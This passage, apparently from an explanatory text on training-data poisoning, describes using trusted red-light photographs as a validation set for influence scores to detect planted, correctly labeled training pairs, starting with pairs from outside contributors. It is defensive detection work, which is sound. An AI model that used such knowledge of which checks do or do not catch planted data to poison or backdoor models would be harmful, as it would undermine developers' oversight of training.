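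The same photographs could help trace the cause if they were used as the validation set for influence scores. If they include red lights with trusted labels, the planted pairs should raise the validation loss even though the pairs are labeled correctly. No other selection method described earlier has a clear basis for detecting them. Scoring a large dataset would take a lot of computation, but a developer who had recorded who supplied each pair could start with those from outside contributors.
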